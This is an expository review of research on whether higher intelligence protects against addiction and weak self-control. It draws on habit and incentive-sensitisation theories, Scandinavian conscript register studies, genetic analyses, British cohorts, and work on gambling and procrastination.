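Suppose that α is 0.1, that a beer after work is worth 10 units, and that its stored value starts at 0. After the first beer the stored value is 1, after the second 1.9, and after the thirtieth about 9.6. The person then starts taking a medicine that makes beer worthless to them. Someone who plans sees at once that beer is no longer worth having, but the stored value is still 9.6, because it falls only when the person drinks a beer and is disappointed. If lemonade has a stored value of 4, it takes nine disappointing beers before habit favours the lemonade.

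This difference between planning and habit is why experimenters can test for habit by making a reward worthless. They train rats to press a lever for food, then feed them until they are full or make the food cause sickness. They deliver no food during the test, so the stored value can't change. Daw and colleagues point out that rats stop pressing after moderate training but carry on after extensive training. Rats that have learned two actions for two different rewards still adjust their behavior to the change, however long their training. Daw and colleagues explain these results by supposing that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain at the time. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each further step ahead takes memory and time and adds errors. A stored value is quick to use and, after enough practice, reliable as long as nothing changes.

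The problem is worse for drinking and overeating than in the beer example because the reward doesn't become worthless. The biscuit still tastes good, and the harm comes too late to affect the stored value. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* shows that such a stored value can produce a preference reversal without hyperbolic discounting. It treats an action's overall value as a weighted average of its planned value and its stored value, where the stored value counts only when a cue such as the biscuit tin is present.

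In a made-up example, a dieter's planned value is 6 for abstaining and 5 for eating a biscuit, so away from the kitchen she intends to abstain. Her stored value is 0 for abstaining and 8 for eating. If planning gets 70% of the weight when she sees the biscuit tin, and the stored value gets 30%, abstaining scores 4.2 and eating scores 5.9, so she eats. Planning would need more than 89% of the weight for her to abstain.

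Intelligence might increase that weight, because planning draws on working memory and speed of thought. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* found in two separate samples that people with higher IQs relied more on planning in a learning task. *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning* (Schad, Jünger and colleagues, 2014), a small study of 29 adults, found that faster thinkers also relied more on planning if their working memory was above average. But nothing in the model suggests that intelligent people store values differently. After thirty beers they have the same habit as anyone else, and it should show when they are tired or busy with something else.

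Whether this protects people depends on what goes wrong in those who can't stop. Their planning may be weak, or repetition may have made their habits strong enough to override even good planning. Either problem could lead a person to keep pressing for a worthless reward. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) treats the question as unresolved in patients. One piece of evidence for weak planning comes from people without a diagnosis. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, found that those who planned more were better at giving up a reward that had lost its value, while the strength of their model-free learning made no difference.

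More recent work questions whether stored rewards are the right model of habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites accounts in which habits grow through repetition. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, past choices give an option a head start, and the person then gathers reasons for and against until one option has enough support. A familiar option can win before the person has gathered enough reasons against it, even if they would have rejected it on reflection. In this model, intelligence gives no particular advantage in avoiding the habit, although a short pause ought to help anyone.

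### Wanting without liking

Habit explains why people repeat an action better than it explains why they feel an urge to do it. A driver who turns towards the old office out of habit on a Saturday feels no desperate wish to go there. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, have argued since 1993 that addiction is driven by a kind of wanting that can occur without liking. They call this wanting incentive salience, the pull that a cue such as the sight of a bottle has on attention and desire.

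Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that the pull of a reward depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but the pleasure of it doesn't. They describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain areas. The rats never ate or drank on their own, yet they licked their lips normally when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. Addictive drugs can have the opposite effect in vulnerable people, who come to want the drug more while liking it the same or less. This happens because repeated bouts of use make the dopamine system overreact to cues for the drug, and the change can last for years.

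Some of the evidence comes from people. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted they were pressing the two buttons equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Up to 45% of patients who take certain dopamine-stimulating medicines for Parkinson's disease get strong new urges, which in some cases become compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

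If wanting can separate from liking, it can also separate from judgement. A drinker may know that the next drink will do harm, and even expect not to enjoy it much, and still want it when they see the bottle. This fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict well. The theory gives no reason to think that intelligence makes anyone less susceptible. Robinson and Berridge list genes, sex, hormones, stress and trauma among the things that make sensitisation more likely, but not reasoning ability. They do accept that the front of the brain can restrain these urges, and that weak self-control makes addiction worse.

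Restraint, however, has to work every time. If a recovering drinker meets five cues a day and resists each with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 30 days without a drink is only about 22%. Better self-control that halves the risk of giving in to each cue raises the chance to about 47%, and avoiding half of the cues has almost the same effect. An intelligent person who is no better than average at resisting could therefore do as well as someone with better self-control by changing their route home, if they thought of it before the craving began.

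Ainslie treats explanations based on cues as rivals to his own, since a cue that suddenly increases desire can reverse a preference whatever the shape of the discount curve. But the two mechanisms could easily work together. For example, a bar on the corner makes a drink more vivid and also makes it available sooner.

### Choice as an explanation of addiction

The psychologist Gene Heyman rejects the idea that addicts are compelled, mainly because most of them stop. *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) uses a survey of more than 42,000 Americans to plot how long addictions last. Half of the people who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at harmful levels within 4 years. For marijuana it took 6 years and for alcohol 16. The proportion who quit each year was roughly constant however long they had been addicted, so these figures imply that about 16% quit each year for cocaine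 and 4% for alcohol. Most quit without treatment. They tended to mention money, the law and respect from their families, which are the kinds of reasons people give for any big decision.

Heyman attributes long-term drug use to melioration, which means choosing whatever is best right now without counting how the choice affects later options. Suppose that for someone who hasn't been using a drug, an ordinary day is worth 10 units and a day with the drug is worth 13. For someone who uses it daily, an ordinary day is worth 4 and a drug day 7. The drug always adds 3 units to the current day, so a person who decides day by day takes it every time, without being compelled to, and ends up with 7 units a day instead of 10. To choose the better option, they need to compare life with the drug to life without it, and Heyman thinks that family, reputation and the future push people to do so.

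On this account, an intelligent person should find it easier to stop, because comparing drinking with sobriety takes some reasoning and people with good jobs have more to lose. In the studies Heyman cites, people with more schooling and higher incomes are more likely to quit, although neither schooling nor income is a measure of intelligence. But the comparison doesn't seem hard. Many drinkers have already concluded that sobriety would be better, and melioration doesn't explain why they don't act on it.

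Defenders of the disease view reply that the recovery figures are less solid than they look. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* points out that some people appear to recover only because the diagnosis isn't fully reliable from one interview to the next. The averages also obscure a minority whose addiction persists. By Heyman's own account, more than 15% of alcoholics were still drinking heavily well into their sixties.

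Robinson and Berridge agree with the choice theorists that addicts make choices, respond to incentives and can often resist, but argue that excessive wanting distorts the choice. They compare it to starvation. A starving person can turn down food once or twice, but few people could do so every time. If this is what compulsion means, showing that addicts respond to rewards and threats doesn't refute it. The American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, a favourite example of the choice theorists, don't refute it either. Only 5% were still addicted in the first year after their return, according to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*. They had new reasons to stop, but they had also left behind nearly every cue they associated with the drug.

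### Doubts that addiction is a habit

Lee Hogarth, a psychologist at the University of Exeter, thinks that addicts are pursuing a goal when they take drugs. He argues that they expect the drug to make them feel better, and that stress, anxiety or low mood can raise its expected value enough to outweigh everything else. In one of his experiments, smokers first smoked as much as they wanted. Those whose mood then improved chose tobacco less often than before, but those whose mood worsened chose it more often.

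*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) also counts the tests of habit theory in drug users. Eight of eleven experiments that made a reward worthless found no sign that drug users, or the more dependent among them, were slower to give it up. In the other three, the participants who did badly had also learned less about how the task worked, such as which response went with which cue. Hogarth suggests they may just have been paying less attention. Four of the nine tests that used a planning task supported habit theory, but in one of those four the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for general mental ability.

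This seriously weakens any argument from planning scores that intelligence protects people. If the tasks are partly intelligence tests, people with higher IQs will naturally do well on them, and their scores are weak evidence that they can stop drinking. On Hogarth's own theory, better planning wouldn't help much anyway, because a miserable person who expects a drink to bring relief is usually right, at least for the evening. Intelligence would have to help by making them less miserable or by helping them find another source of relief.

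Robinson and Berridge share his doubts about habit and add that addicts often have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase in difficult conditions, which a fixed routine can't do. If they are right, the ability to plan can help people continue an addiction as well as try to stop.

Habit theory still has supporters. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, objects that its critics exaggerate the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. They think that planning and habit differ by degree, and that drug use can become habitual in particular circumstances, such as stress, while the person plans normally in the rest of life. They also answer Hogarth's charge that habit theory portrays drug users as intellectually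 impaired, arguing that everyone needs the ability to form habits, since without it nobody could drive and hold a complicated conversation at the same time. On this view, a surgeon could plan operations expertly all day and still pour a drink out of habit on a stressful evening.

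## Population records of IQ and later addiction

Models of habit, craving and choice all allow for intelligent people to become addicted, but they don't show how often it happens. Researchers can estimate this from Scandinavian records. For decades the armed forces of Sweden, Norway and Denmark gave an intelligence test to almost every young man in their countries, and researchers have since linked the scores to medical records from later life.

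### Half a million Swedish men

Capusan, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder*, followed 573,855 Swedish men born between 1950 and 1962 who took the army's test at about 18. None of them had a diagnosed drinking or drug problem by then. The researchers searched national registers for later diagnoses of alcohol use disorder and for deaths from alcohol, up to an average age of about 60.

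| | Low IQ | Middle IQ | High IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 119,217 | 303,778 | 150,860 |
| Later alcohol use disorder | 11,876 (10.0%) | 19,434 (6.4%) | 6,023 (4.0%) |
| Share of all cases | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Parent with an alcohol or drug disorder | 11.6% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Crowded childhood home | 25.4% | 17.4% | 10.2% |

Men with high IQs made up 26% of the cohort and 16% of the cases. They were a little over half as likely as everyone else to develop the disorder (4.0% compared with 7.4%), but 6,023 of them still did.

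The high group must include men with IQs as low as roughly 110, because it contains 26% of the men. Capusan and colleagues describe it as at least one standard deviation above average, but only about 16% of men should score that high.

The table also shows that high-IQ men tended to come from less troubled homes. After the researchers adjusted for this and for depression, anxiety and ADHD, high-IQ men developed the disorder at 60% of the middle group's rate (hazard ratio 0.60). For low-IQ men, the adjustment reduced the ratio from 1.64 to 1.43. Risk changed more steeply at the low end of the IQ scale than at the high end, so low IQ seems to matter more than high IQ.

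Heavy drinking can also lower test scores, which is why it matters that the men took the test so young. A Danish study shows how large the distortion could otherwise be. Grønkjær, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligence Test Scores Before and After Alcohol-Related Disorders*, gave 2,499 men the same test at about 20 and again at about 62. Those who received an alcohol-related hospital diagnosis had averaged 95.0 the first time, against 100.5 for the rest. By 62 the averages were 86.4 and 95.7. Only about 60% of the gap at 62 had existed at 20, and a study that tested men just once, in middle age, would have blamed all of it on low intelligence. (Only 13% of the men invited took part, and they were healthier and better educated than those who didn't.)

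Hospital records mostly show severe cases. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) instead used family doctors' diagnoses for 272,351 men in Norway aged 36 to 40. The Norwegian army reports test scores in nine bands, with each step up equal to 7.5 IQ points. Each step up was associated with 0.76 times the odds of a chronic alcohol abuse diagnosis and 0.71 times the odds of a drug abuse diagnosis. For a difference of 15 IQ points, the odds were 0.58 times as high for alcohol abuse and 0.50 times as high for drug abuse.

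Nordmo and colleagues also checked whether mental disorders were more common among the highest scorers, because an earlier survey of American members of Mensa, the high-IQ society, had found higher rates than expected. They found no such rise among men in the top band, who scored above about 96% of the population. People who join a high-IQ society may differ from others with the same scores. The Norwegian scores predicted alcohol diagnoses poorly for individuals, accounting for only about 2% of the variation in who had one.

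### Comparing brothers

Researchers can adjust for household crowding, but not for everything that happens in a family. Brothers mostly share their parents, neighbourhood and family income, and they share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the brother with the higher IQ still has a lower risk of addiction, family background is a much less likely explanation.

Capusan and colleagues compared nearly 192,000 brothers. Those with low IQs had 1.37 times their middle-IQ brothers' hazard of addiction, close to the figure for the whole cohort. The protection from high IQ was statistically significant in the whole cohort but not in the comparison between brothers.

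Too few cases could produce this result even if the protection were real. The confidence interval for the low-IQ brothers ran from 1.22 to 1.55. The disorder is rarer among high-IQ men, so that comparison had fewer cases, but a rough calculation suggests that it should still have detected a hazard ratio of about 0.87 or lower. Low statistical power could therefore hide a 10% reduction in risk, but probably not the 40% reduction found in the cohort (a hazard ratio of 0.60). Most of the apparent protection must have disappeared when the researchers compared men from the same family.

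Some of the shrinkage may come from measurement error in the test. Error accounts for about 23% of the variation in the Norwegian scores, but it makes up more of the difference between brothers, whose true scores are closer together than those of unrelated people. If brothers' scores correlate at 0.4, error accounts for about 38% of the variation in the gaps between them. That would weaken a real effect by about a fifth, turning a hazard ratio of 0.60 into 0.66. Differences between families are a more likely explanation for the rest.

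The Norwegian data show the same pattern for alcohol but not for drugs. After Nordmo and colleagues controlled for the parents' income and education and each man's own education, the odds ratio was 0.81 per band for both alcohol and drug abuse. When they compared brothers, the ratio for alcohol rose to 0.92, much closer to no effect, while the ratio for drugs stayed at 0.80. Family background seems to explain much of the link between intelligence and drinking problems but little of the link with drug problems.

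Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and risk for substance misuse in men*, studied alcohol and drugs together in 1.36 million Swedish men, counting court convictions as well as treatment and deaths. The hazard ratio was 1.29 for each band lower on the test, and fell only to 1.21 when they compared full brothers. This is compatible with the seemingly weaker result for high-IQ brothers in the other Swedish study. Latvala and colleagues averaged over the whole range of scores, so a large effect among low scorers could hide a small one among high scorers, and they also included drugs.

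Their study also compared identical with non-identical twins, full brothers with half-brothers, and brothers who grew up together with brothers who grew up apart. The comparisons suggested that the link was mainly genetic. The correlation between the genetic influences on test scores and those on substance misuse was between −0.39 and −0.52, meaning that genes linked to higher scores also tend to be linked to less misuse. The genes might raise intelligence, which then protects people. Or they might separately affect intelligence and another trait, such as impulsiveness, in which case intelligence itself would not protect people.

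### Mendelian randomisation

Mendelian randomisation is a way of using genes to test whether one trait causes another. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so inheritance works a little like a clinical trial that assigns people to treatments by lottery. Many genetic variants raise test scores by a tiny amount. If intelligence protects people from addiction, a variant that raises scores should also lower the risk of addiction, in proportion to its effect on scores:

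effect of intelligence on addiction = variant's effect on addiction ÷ variant's effect on intelligence

If a genetic variant raises test scores by 0.02 standard deviations and lowers the log odds of addiction by 0.004, dividing the change in log odds by the change in scores gives −0.2. That would mean each additional standard deviation of intelligence multiplies the odds of addiction by about 0.82. One variant's estimate is almost useless by itself, so researchers combine estimates from many variants, giving more weight to the precise ones.

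Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Intelligence Affect Alcohol-, Smoking-, and Physical Activity-Related Behaviors?*, set out the three assumptions. The variants must be reliably linked to intelligence, must not be linked to anything that confounds the comparison, and must affect addiction only through intelligence. Researchers can check the first easily, but the others are hard or impossible to verify. If a variant made children both better at reasoning and less impulsive, it would break the third assumption, and the benefit of being less impulsive would be wrongly attributed to intelligence. Parents also complicate the comparison, because a child who inherits variants for high scores usually has a parent who carries them too and who may provide a better-off home.

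Capusan and colleagues combined genetic data on the test performance of 257,481 people with data on alcohol use disorder in 753,248 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. They found signs that some variants act through routes other than test performance, so they relied on an analysis that discards variants with outlying results. A genetic tendency towards lower test performance raised the risk of alcohol use disorder, and Finnish data on half a million people showed the same effect. But the tendency had no significant effect on how much people drank. On this evidence, intelligence has more to do with whether drinking becomes a disorder than with the amount people drink.

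In the American, British and Australian data, test performance had no further effect once the researchers accounted for genetic influences on how long people stay in education. Intelligence might protect people in those countries mainly by getting them through school and into better jobs. In the Finnish data, however, the effect of test performance grew after the same adjustment, and education had no separate effect. Capusan and colleagues suggest that education buffers the risk in countries with more equal access to schooling and health care, and widens the gap in less equal ones.

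These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. The genetic influences on test performance and education correlate at about 0.65, so any model will have difficulty separating their effects. The estimate that 55% of the effect runs through education had a standard error of 50 percentage points, which makes it compatible with none of the effect or all of it. In Finland as elsewhere, performance no longer had a significant effect on the disorder when the researchers accounted for the genetic influences on education that are separate from cognitive performance, which may include personality and self-regulation. This counts somewhat against the idea that reasoning ability protects people by itself.

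The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because many people in the genetic studies took their tests as adults. A gene that made people drink heavily could have lowered their scores through drinking, and would then look like a gene for low intelligence. Capusan and colleagues' checks supported the direction they had assumed. Li and colleagues, who also used Finnish records, estimated that each additional standard deviation of intelligence multiplied the odds of alcohol dependence by 0.75. But once they allowed for measurement error, their checks raised the possibility that the effect ran the other way.

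Capusan and colleagues also studied 5,424 American men and women who had been interviewed about all eleven signs of alcohol use disorder. They gave each person a polygenic score for cognitive performance, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People in the top tenth of scores had 35% lower odds of the disorder than people in the bottom tenth. Unlike in Sweden, the difference seemed to come from the highest scorers, who were less likely than average to have the disorder, while the lowest scorers were no more likely than average to have it. So it is still uncertain whether high intelligence protects people or only low intelligence puts them at risk.

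### British children who grew up to drink more

British studies seem to contradict this. Batty, Deary and colleagues (2008), in *Childhood mental ability and adult alcohol intake and alcohol problems*, followed 8,170 people born in 1970. Those who had scored higher on mental ability tests at age 10 drank more, and more often, at 30 and were more likely to be problem drinkers, which the researchers called unexpected. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of problem drinking were 1.38 times as high among women and 1.17 times as high among men for each additional standard deviation of ability.

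Hatch, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Childhood cognitive ability and adult mental health*, found something similar in 1,875 people born in 1946. At 53, those who had been more able children were more likely to score as potential alcohol abusers on a screening questionnaire called CAGE. Its four questions are whether people have ever felt they should cut down on their drinking, been annoyed by criticism of it, felt guilty about it, or had a drink first thing in the morning.

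Two of those questions depend on how people judge their own drinking, so someone who shares a bottle of wine most evenings and worries about their liver may score higher than a heavier drinker who has never worried. The result might mean that intelligent people have more trouble with alcohol, or that they are quicker to decide they drink too much. Even in the second case, some of them may be people who think they should drink less and don't.

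*Correlates of Adult Binge Drinking*, another study of a British cohort, found that intelligent children grew up to drink more often but were less likely to binge. Frequent drinking can mean a glass of wine with dinner five nights a week, which may do little harm.

Rogne, Pedersen and Von Soest (2020), in *Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences*, found a similar split in about 1,100 young Norwegian men. At age 28, men who scored 15 IQ points higher had drunk on about 0.6 more occasions in the past four weeks, compared with an average of 4.7. They did not get drunk more often, and they scored no differently on AUDIT, a ten-item questionnaire on harmful drinking. But three of the ten questions are about consumption, so drinking more often could have raised the more intelligent men's AUDIT scores and hidden a lower rate of actual problems.

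These men came from the same country, were born in the same decade, and had taken the same army test as the men in Nordmo and colleagues' study. One study found no link between IQ and harmful drinking while the other found a strong one, most likely because they measured different things. A questionnaire average mostly reflects ordinary young men's drinking, while a diagnosis at 36 to 40 identifies the few with serious drinking problems. Intelligence could have little to do with how heavily a typical 28-year-old drinks and still affect who has a serious drinking problem ten years later.

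Rogne and colleagues also think drinking cultures matter. When Swedes born around 1950 started drinking, people in Sweden and Norway drank little overall but often binged on spirits at weekends. Norwegians later took up wine on weekdays, often with meals. This change could explain why older Swedish studies found that more intelligent men drank less, while newer studies elsewhere find that they drink more. It doesn't account for the results on alcohol disorders, which Nordmo and colleagues found in men who grew up during the change.

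### The novelty hypothesis

In *Intelligence and substance use* (2010), the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa and his colleague Hellberg argue on evolutionary grounds that more intelligent people are more likely to take up things that human ancestors did not encounter. They count alcohol, tobacco and illegal drugs among these things, so they predict that more intelligent people will use more of all three.

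Their own data only partly support this. Intelligent children in both Britain and the United States grew up to drink more, but the prediction held for tobacco only among Americans and for illegal drugs only among the British. Americans and Britons share an evolutionary past, so differences between the two countries are more likely to come from custom, price or law. Cigarettes fit the hypothesis especially badly. They are as new as cocaine, yet several later studies found that intelligent people smoke less.

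University attendance may be a simpler explanation than Kanazawa's. *How Competent are Adolescent Bullying Perpetrators and Victims*, a study of two Dutch cohorts, found that more intelligent adolescents drank more as young adults and, in one cohort, used more cannabis. The researchers suggest that intelligent teenagers are more likely to become students, who tend to use these substances, but they did not test this. In Rogne and colleagues' study, adjusting for family background removed a third of the link between IQ and drinking frequency, which also fits a social explanation. Even if Kanazawa is right that people start because of a taste for novelty, that would not explain why they are unable to stop.

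### From trying a drug to being addicted

People with higher IQs can be more likely to try a drug but less likely to become addicted to it. Suppose 60 in 100 people with high IQs try a drug and 5% of those who try it become addicted, while 40 in 100 people with low IQs try it and 15% of those become addicted. Then 3 in 100 people in the high-IQ group become addicted, compared with 6 in 100 in the low-IQ group.

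Two studies fit this pattern. In *Intelligence quotient in childhood and the risk of illegal drug use*, White, Gale and Batty (2012) asked 6,713 Britons born in 1958 whether they had ever used various drugs by age 42. Among women, each additional 15 points of childhood IQ was associated with 1.30 times the odds of having tried cannabis and 1.66 times the odds of having tried cocaine. The associations were weaker in men. But in *Cognitive ability in early adulthood as a predictor of habitual drug use*, White, Mortensen and Batty (2012) studied drug use at least once a week among 14,362 American veterans of the Vietnam era. For every drug studied, men with higher IQs were less likely to be habitual users, with odds ratios of 0.69 for cocaine and 0.80 for heroin.

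The veterans' results became much weaker after adjustment for socioeconomic status. This is hard to interpret because the adjustment included status in later life as well as earlier. A man might avoid heroin because he has a good job, and have the job because he is intelligent. Adjusting for the job would then remove part of the effect of intelligence.

The ratios below show roughly how the odds change for someone who scores one standard deviation higher. The studies adjusted for different things, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

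| Outcome | People studied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used cocaine by 42 (White and colleagues) | British women | 1.66 |
| Ever used cannabis by 42 (White and colleagues) | British women | 1.30 |
| Problem drinking at 30 (Batty and colleagues) | British women | 1.38 |
| Problem drinking at 30 (Batty and colleagues) | British men | 1.17 |
| Chronic alcohol abuse, doctor's diagnosis (Nordmo and colleagues) | Norwegian men | 0.58 |
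| Drug abuse, doctor's diagnosis (Nordmo and colleagues) | Norwegian men | 0.50 |
| Conviction, treatment or death, alcohol or drugs (Latvala and colleagues; hazard ratio) | Swedish men | 0.60 |

Smoking doesn't follow the pattern, since intelligent children are less likely even to try it. *Do Executive Function and Impulsivity Predict Adolescent Health Behaviour* (Stautz, Pechey and colleagues, 2016) used a cohort of 6,069 children from south-west England who took an IQ test at 8. By 13, children who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.13 times the odds of having had a whole alcoholic drink, but 0.88 times the odds of having smoked a cigarette.

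The researchers then added parents' ratings of how impulsive each child was, along with tests of attention, memory and the ability to hold back a response. The link between IQ and drinking hardly changed. The ratio for smoking moved from 0.88 to 0.93 and was no longer significant, while more impulsive children were clearly more likely to have smoked. Intelligent children may avoid cigarettes because they are less impulsive. But a shift from 0.88 to 0.93 is small, and the interval around the new figure ran from 0.83 to 1.05, so some effect of intelligence could remain. (Other studies have tested childhood self-control as a predictor in its own right.)

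The test of holding back comes closest to resisting a temptation that is already present. Children had to press a button when they saw a letter, unless they heard a beep. Their scores were almost unrelated to their IQ and didn't predict who would smoke or drink. But single tests of this kind are unreliable in children, so this is weak evidence that the ability doesn't matter.

### What the registers miss

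Most people with a drinking problem never appear in a medical register. One in six receives treatment, according to *Alcohol use disorder and IQ*, The Mental Elf's commentary on the Swedish study. If intelligent people are better at hiding a problem or less likely to see a doctor about it, the registers will overstate how well protected they are. Nordmo and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

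In Sweden, the registers show the disorder in 10.0% of low-IQ men and 4.0% of high-IQ men. For differences in registration to explain this whole gap, a low-IQ man with the disorder would have to be 2.5 times as likely to end up in the registers as a high-IQ man with it. The gap between the middle and high groups is easier to explain by registration, because it needs a factor of only 1.6. The American interviews offer some reassurance that registration isn't the whole explanation, because interviewers asked everyone the same questions and people with higher polygenic scores still had lower odds of the disorder.

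Money can also reduce the consequences that bring a problem to the attention of doctors and courts. A well-paid man who drinks heavily can take a taxi home and is less likely to lose his house. Richer people drink more but suffer less harm from it, which researchers call the alcohol harm paradox. Rogne and colleagues suggest that intelligence might also reduce harm, by changing how people behave when they drink and what risks they take. They tested this in their Norwegian sample and found that IQ did not change the relationship between frequent drinking and its consequences.

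Conscript records also contain no women. In the British studies, the links between high intelligence and drinking or drug use were strongest among women, so the Scandinavian results for men may not apply to women. The American sample again helps somewhat, because it included both sexes.

### Gambling, gaming and obsessive-compulsive disorder

Gambling shows the same difference between doing something and having a problem with it. Rai, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Estimated verbal IQ and the odds of problem gambling*, analysed interviews with 7,403 adults in England. More than two thirds had gambled in the past year, and IQ had no strong link with whether they did. Only 0.7% were problem gamblers, but the odds of being one doubled with each standard deviation drop in IQ, after adjustment for income, impulsivity, drinking and other factors. That rate implies only about 50 problem gamblers,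 so the true increase could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.4-fold. This study also measured IQ and gambling at the same time, though it estimated IQ from a reading test.

*Disordered gambling in a longitudinal birth cohort* (Slutske, Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of timing. It followed about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973 until they were 45. Higher childhood intelligence predicted less disordered gambling, with an odds ratio of 0.81. This link is much weaker than the one in England, but the study used a far looser definition of disordered gambling, which 180 of 975 people met at some point. Childhood social class predicted disordered gambling slightly better than intelligence did, and poor self-control predicted it about as well as intelligence.

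Evidence on computer games is thinner. *Association of General Cognitive Functions with Gaming Use in Young Adults* compared 64 people diagnosed with internet gaming disorder with other gamers and with people who didn't play, and found lower IQs in those with the disorder. All 160 participants took the tests after the gaming had started, so the study can't show which came first.

*Texas State researcher dispels 115-year-old myth propagated by Freud* (Blaschke, 2017) describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Amitai Abramovitch and colleagues, which pooled 98 studies comparing the IQs of people with and without obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder scored slightly lower overall and on verbal tests, and moderately lower on performance tests, which involve tasks such as arranging blocks. Their averages were still within the normal range. These results contradict the traditional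 belief that people with the disorder are unusually intelligent. Abramovitch and colleagues traced that belief to a French physician, whose view Sigmund Freud made popular.

The meta-analysis doesn't show that low intelligence causes the disorder. Some performance tests have a time limit, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to work slowly, so the disorder may lower their scores. The meta-analysis does refute the idea that compulsions are a side effect of high intelligence.

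### Whether intelligence helps people stop

The Swedish study measured the time to a man's first diagnosis, so it contains no information about recovery. The other registers contain little, because a man who has one bad year of drinking and a man who drinks himself to death can count as one case each.

Li and colleagues' genetic study is one of the few to look at whether people stop. Each additional standard deviation of genetically predicted intelligence multiplied the odds that a smoker had quit by 1.33. If half of smokers with average intelligence quit, about 57% of those one standard deviation above average would. The checks that cast doubt on the direction of the effects on alcohol dependence and smoking did not do so for quitting. But the estimate still depends on the assumption that the genetic variants work only through intelligence, and it covers only smoking.

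The data on New Zealand gamblers give less support to the idea that intelligence protects people. Of the 180 people who had a gambling problem at some point, 129 reported it at only one assessment and 51 at more than one. People who grew up in poorer homes were more likely to have the problem again. Slutske and colleagues report no such difference for childhood intelligence, but with only 51 recurrent cases they could easily have missed a modest one.

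## Intelligence, self-control and procrastination in tests and questionnaires

Medical registers record who developed a drinking problem, but not whether intelligent people are better at carrying out what they decide. To study this more directly, psychologists give people an intelligence test, then either ask about their everyday behaviour or have them choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Intelligence is almost unrelated to people's answers about their behaviour, but modestly related to their choices.

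### Procrastination

Procrastination may be the most common form of akrasia. In *The Nature of Procrastination*, Steel (2007) defines it as delaying something one intends to do "despite expecting to be worse off for the delay". He cites a survey in which over 95% of procrastinators wanted to procrastinate less.

Steel pooled the results of 216 works on procrastination. Fourteen samples, with 2,151 people in all, included a measure of intelligence or scholastic aptitude, and its correlation with procrastination was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09). At that correlation, about 51 in 100 people in the upper half on intelligence would also be in the upper half on procrastination, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation with impulsiveness was much stronger, at 0.41, so about 63 in 100 people in the upper half on impulsiveness would be in the upper half on procrastination. The correlation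 with conscientiousness was −0.62, but that is partly circular, because one common conscientiousness questionnaire includes the statement "I waste a lot of time before settling down to work."

Procrastinators' problem is mostly that they don't do the work they intend to do. In eight samples, the amount of work people intended to do was unrelated to how much they procrastinated (−0.03). But in six samples that compared plans with actual work, procrastinators fell further short of their plans (0.29). The shortfall was larger when they planned two weeks ahead than when they planned one week ahead, but just before the deadline they did more than they had planned. Steel gives no correlation between intelligence and the size of this gap between intention and behaviour, which would be a better test than a general questionnaire.

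Steel's theory of motivation suggests why intelligence might matter so little:

motivation = (expectancy × value) ÷ (sensitivity to delay × delay)

Expectancy is how confident a person is of succeeding. Suppose an essay is worth 100 units to a student who thinks she has an 80% chance of doing it well, her sensitivity to delay is 1 per day, and an evening with friends is always worth 5 units. She starts work when the deadline is 16 days away, because the essay's value to her is then 80 ÷ 16 = 5, the same as the evening's. A more able student who is certain of success starts with 20 days left. But if the first student were half as sensitive to delay, she would start with 32 days left. If ability works mainly through confidence, it makes students start only a few days earlier.

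Confidence can also lead people to procrastinate. Steel describes an experiment in which extremely optimistic people were more likely to put off an unpleasant task, because they thought they could delay and still finish in time. A student who has always managed to write a good essay in two days has some reason to start late, and may keep starting late when the essays get longer.

Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a similar result more recently. In *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "conscientiousness"?*, they gave 477 people a questionnaire on industriousness with statements such as "I begin tasks right away" and "I find it hard to get down to work". The correlation between industriousness and IQ was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

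### Conscientiousness

There is much more evidence on conscientiousness. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 214 samples with 120,885 people and found a correlation of −0.02 between conscientiousness and intelligence. They also looked at the trait's components, since the average could hide differences between them. Self-discipline, the component closest to carrying out one's plans, had a correlation of −0.04 with intelligence, and deliberation, or thinking before acting, had one of −0.01. Of the six components in the most widely used questionnaire, only competence had a positive correlation (0.05), and it is measured partly by people's own reports of how well they have done in life. Intelligent people were slightly less fond of order and tidiness, whichever questionnaire the researchers used.

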